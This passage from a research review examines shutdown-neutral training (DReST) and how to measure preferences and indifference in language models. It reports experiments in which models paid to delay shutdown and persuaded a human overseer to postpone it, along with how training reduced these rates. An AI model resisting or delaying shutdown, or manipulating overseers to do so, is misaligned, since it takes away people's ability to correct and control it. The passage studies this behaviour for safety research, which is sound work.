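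Cullen and colleagues extended this work to neural networks. They trained DReST agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 gridworlds the agents hadn't seen in training. The agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, roughly what an agent would get by choosing one length 79 per cent of the time in every gridworld. They collected about 74 per cent of the coin value available at their chosen length, which was 11 per cent more than ordinary agents with PPO and 18 per cent more with A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

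They also trained language models to choose between written descriptions of trajectories. In the first version of the work, one model scored 0.96 for neutrality and always picked the best trajectory of its chosen length. The later experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents* used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added 500 prompts unlike those in training. In these prompts, the model could make a longer trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. Doing so always raised its expected score, as in the example of paying to delay shutdown.

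| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

DReST training made both models choose almost evenly between short and long trajectories, and roughly halved the average chance that they would accept a loss to influence shutdown. A fully neutral model would never do this, so both models were still far from neutral. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the rate of influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown fell from 91 to 47 per cent.

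### The price of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short trajectory or 100 in a long one. A DReST agent that behaves perfectly chooses each trajectory half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long trajectory, because the DReST agent still chooses it only half the time.

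The usefulness score in these experiments doesn't reflect the loss. It measures only the share of coins the agent collects from those available at the chosen length, so both agents would score 1. Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They don't train for it because an agent that always chose the longer trajectory would prefer to keep running and might resist shutdown.

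Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in ways that matter. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems about this leave out an important step, which is asking the agent to shut down. In his view, the request would serve as a warning that continuing might be catastrophic, and an agent that cares about people's preferences would take it seriously. Thornley and colleagues, however, intend neutrality as a second line of defence for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and such agents might understand the warning but not care.

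### Is choosing at random only a habit?

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one trajectory to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. On this definition, the trained models lack a preference between most short and long trajectories. But people sometimes choose at random for other reasons, as when a good player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move a third of the time because they prefer to win. DReST makes random choice the best way to earn reward, so an agent might choose randomly to get something it wants, or because it has learned to do so whenever a question looks like those in training.

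Thornley and colleagues argue that a capable agent is unlikely to choose randomly between lengths and then give something up to make one of them more likely. It would be like someone who decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it, when they could have picked the outcome they wanted for free. Training should remove such wasteful behaviour. This argument is persuasive if the agent treats choosing a length and changing the odds of a length as the same kind of choice, but it may never do so if its random choosing is a habit that only certain prompts trigger.

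The test with costly influence differs from training, so it helps check whether the models had just learned to split choices evenly. That habit would have moved both models towards 50 per cent, but Llama went from 42 to 23 per cent and Qwen from 62 to 30.

Llama, however, may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown. In one set of control prompts, influencing shutdown raised the score at every length, so a neutral agent should have done it, but Llama still tended not to. Qwen behaved more as the theory predicts. It favoured influencing shutdown when that raised the score at every length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference, and weakly disfavoured it when it lowered the score.

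Even Qwen's results are hard to describe as a preference. Neutrality requires an agent always to refuse to influence shutdown when doing so has a cost. By the paper's definition, a model that accepts the cost 30 per cent of the time has no preference between accepting and refusing.

The small-improvement test could provide better evidence. A direct version would take one trained agent and keep adding coins to the long trajectory. The experiments with coins of different values don't quite do this, because Thornley and colleagues trained new agents for each value. If a single agent always took the larger of two coins at the same length but still chose each length equally often as coins were added, its choices would look like a gap. If it chose the long trajectory more often with each added coin, they would look more like a noisy preference for coins.

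A habit would be enough for shutting an agent down if it held in every situation that mattered. But a capable agent may find ways to delay shutdown that look nothing like the options in its training prompts, and a habit tied to those prompts might not carry over.

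## Do language models show indifference in their own choices?

The agents in the shutdown experiments chose at random because their training rewarded it. Researchers have looked for preferences in ordinary language models, mostly by asking them to choose between two outcomes. These tests usually allow only those two answers, so a model without a preference still has to pick one.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

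Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They asked which outcome the model would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". For most experiments they ran the prompt ten times with the outcomes in each order, giving 20 answers per pair. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a sample and concentrated on pairs where the preference looked close.

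They then fitted a utility model that gives each outcome a mean utility and a spread, using the same normal-distribution formula as distributional preference learning. The model predicts an even split between two outcomes only when their means are equal.

Such utilities fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, and these models named their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of their answers to open questions. The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

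They also treat larger models' greater confidence as a sign of more complete preferences. But completeness allows ties, so greater confidence shows only that a model has fewer apparent ties.

### Always "A"

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Averaging over the two orders gives each option 50 per cent. They interpret this as indifference, with the model defaulting to "A" when it has no preference. On a sample of other low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o again tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

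A model that does prefer one option could give the same answers if it also has a position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. Let b be the position bias and d the preference for the money, and suppose the log-odds of answering "A" are b + d when the money comes first and b − d when the car does. The table shows the case b = 6.

| Preference for the money, d | Picks money if there were no bias | Picks money when it comes first | Picks money when it comes second | Average | Chance that all 20 answers are "A" |
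|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50.0% | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% | 93% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% | 4.7% | 52.4% | 61% |

Twenty answers of "A" therefore fit an indifferent model, but they also fit one that would pick the money 73 per cent of the time without the bias.

Mazeika and colleagues give two arguments for their reading. First, GPT-4o consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. This shows that its answers depend on the options, but a model with a position bias would do the same once its preference outweighed the bias. Second, the utility model predicted held-out choices better when it used the average of both orders. This supports averaging but doesn't show indifference, because averaging also removes much of the distortion from a position bias.

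Smaller changes in the amount would be more informative. If GPT-4o prefers more money to less, at most one amount can tie exactly with the car. If it answered "A" in both orders at $2,900, $3,000 and $3,100, indifference couldn't explain all three results.

Position bias can produce a semiorder. Researchers often set a model's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its answers, so that it always gives the most likely one. At that setting, the model in the table would choose the money in both orders only if d were above 6, and the car in both orders only if d were below −6. Between those values, it would answer "A" in both orders, which looks like a tie. The bias acts like Luce's just noticeable difference, so these apparent ties aren't transitive.

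Two identical options are tied by construction. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used such pairs in one of six tests of models choosing between investments. An unbiased model should give both labels the same probability. This test and one that added a clearly worse third option produced the weakest results of the six. A model can therefore favour a label when the options are identical, but favouring a label doesn't by itself show that two options are equally good.

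Buchanan and Foster estimate position bias separately instead of treating it as indifference. For models with public weights, they read the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each answer. In the second row of the table, the log-odds of "A" are 7 in one order and 5 in the other. Half the difference is the preference, 1, and half the sum is the bias, 6, and neither can be calculated from twenty answers of "A".

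Mazeika and colleagues treat answers that change with the order of the options as ties. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instead counts them, along with answers such as "undecidable", as violations of completeness, meaning that the model lacks a preference rather than being indifferent. Neither interpretation follows from the answers alone.

### Letting the model decline

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o seemed to value lives in different countries unequally only because it was forced to choose. They had it compare 11 countries in pairs, in both orders, on two scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences result largely from how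 researchers ask the question.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people more if asked outright, and that only the overall pattern of its choices reveals the difference. On this view, "No preference" may be the answer that training has taught the model to give on sensitive subjects. The two studies also measured different things, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings while Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of lives. A useful next step would be to have GPT-4o choose between saving ten lives in one country and eleven in another, with "No preference" as a third option. If it valued lives equally and preferred to save more of them, it should choose the eleven.

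A model that is indifferent between options could still rank them consistently when forced to choose, by breaking ties with a fixed rule such as alphabetical order. Some choices do seem to follow such rules. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examined choices between arbitrary items such as names and numbers, and found many features that were significantly more or less common among winning items than chance would predict. Forced choices alone don't show whether a model is applying a tie-breaking rule or slightly prefers those features.

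Neutral answers are common in other tests too. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two answers made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of responses, depending on the model. The models varied even more on concrete dilemmas. Llama models mostly picked a side, versions of Mistral-3-8B almost never did, and Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 per cent of the time.

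Only the answer "Equal Preference" indicates a tie. "Depends" could mean that the question leaves out something important or that the model can't rank the two values, so the combined rate for both answers overstates how often models report indifference. Some models, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly answered "Depends".

The neutral answers were informative, however. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values by each model's stated preferences and compared this ranking with one from its forced choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could decline to state a preference. This suggests that many of the preferences it stated when it had to pick were close to arbitrary, and that it tended to decline in those cases when it could. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation often fell to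 zero or below, because too few decisive choices remained.

A model that picks a middle option isn't necessarily indifferent. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model chose "Balanced" every time over options that favoured itself or other people. Someone who splits $10 equally may strongly prefer that to either extreme.

Offering a neutral answer does not always change the result. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which tested models for social bias, found that adding one rarely shifted their preferences by more than five percentage points. When the models did not abstain, they favoured much the same groups as when they were forced to choose. A model's abstention rate was also a poor guide to how biased it was.

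The rate of declared ties also depends on the prompt. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge pairs of arguments. Mistral-7B declared ties in up to 92 per cent of comparisons when it had to reason first, but in far fewer when the prompt included worked examples. Human judges had declared ties in 14 to 18 per cent. The models were judging the quality of arguments, however, rather than expressing their own preferences.

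### Changing the wording

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages and with different phrasing, punctuation and labels, and found that GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated. This is good evidence that its choices are not merely random. But the correlation over hundreds of outcomes can be high even if close pairs often change order. Suppose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds an independent error of 0.1 to every outcome. The correlation between two wordings would be 0.99, yet the order of two outcomes with equal true utility would differ between them half the time.

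An average over wordings can also hide real disagreement between them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings describe a model's choices better than one ranking with noise. If a model preferred the money under half the wordings and the car under the rest, its average would be 50 per cent even though it was never indifferent. The evenly divided judges discussed earlier are a similar case.

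Giving choices consequences is another way to test whether preferences are more than an artefact. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. It found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedious work, and these preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found no clear link between fitted utilities and the quality of a model's work, even though the outcomes it compared differed widely in utility. Models may therefore consistently choose some outcomes over others without working harder for the ones they choose.

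### Improving one option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the closest thing to a large-scale small-improvement test. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. Models then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, answering ten times in each order. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make it win less often.

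On average, only 59.5 per cent of the resulting curves never fell, and the figure for individual models ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. In the clearest failures, a model prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, but prefers B to the improved A. Neither a tie nor a preferential gap would explain this cycle. Many failures may be slight, however, because changing one answer out of 20 can make a curve fall.

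In the small-improvement pattern, a model with a gap would prefer a slightly improved A to A but rank neither against B. Ajayi and colleagues report a similar result for Claude Opus 4.6, which almost always recognised the better version but whose average win rate against other outcomes hardly rose from the worst version to the best. They also report that models usually chose one side nearly every time instead of splitting evenly. A win rate that stays near 0 or 100 per cent means that the improvement was too small to overturn a clear preference, so these results don't establish a gap.

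Their measure also treats gaps inconsistently. A model that answered "A" every time would have a win rate of 50 per cent for all seven versions, so its curve would pass. But a model that flipped a fair coin for each answer would almost always fail, because over seven sets of 20 flips, the win rate has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of never falling from one set to the next. A better test would start with pairs on which the model seems to have no preference, improve each side in turn by a small amount, and report how often the improved side wins in both orders.

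### How many choices would show a 51–49 preference?

Even without any position bias, choice frequencies can't prove an exact tie. Suppose a model picks one option with probability p, and we want an 80 per cent chance of detecting that p isn't one half, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The number of independent choices we need is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5)]².

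| True split | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 190 |
| 55–45 | about 780 |
| 51–49 | about 19,600 |
| 50.1–49.9 | about 2 million |

With 20 answers, even a 14–6 split is consistent with a fair coin at this level. Fitting one utility model to many pairs makes better use of the data, because each outcome's utility is estimated from all its comparisons, but this depends on the utility model being right.

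Position bias makes the problem worse. Detecting the preference of d = 1 in the earlier table would take about 35 choices with no bias but about 3,500 with a bias of 6, because nearly every answer is then "A" and only the rare exceptions carry any information.

The answers must also vary independently. Repeating a prompt at zero temperature mostly returns the same answer, so we would learn little more from 20,000 repetitions than from one. Lowering the temperature, but not to zero, can magnify a weak preference. A 51–49 split corresponds to log-odds of 0.04. Dividing the temperature by ten raises this to 0.4, or about 60–40, which we could detect with only about 200 choices. An exact tie would stay at 50–50. But the lower temperature also magnifies position bias, so this works only if that bias is very small.

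For models with public weights, researchers can read the log-odds directly instead of sampling choices. They would almost always find some difference, and would then have to check whether it survives a change of wording. Showing that any preference is smaller than some chosen limit is more realistic than showing exact indifference. If a model were split evenly on a prompt, researchers would need about 21,400 sampled choices for an 80 per cent chance of showing, with the usual 5 per cent error rate, that the split lies between 49–51 and 51–49.
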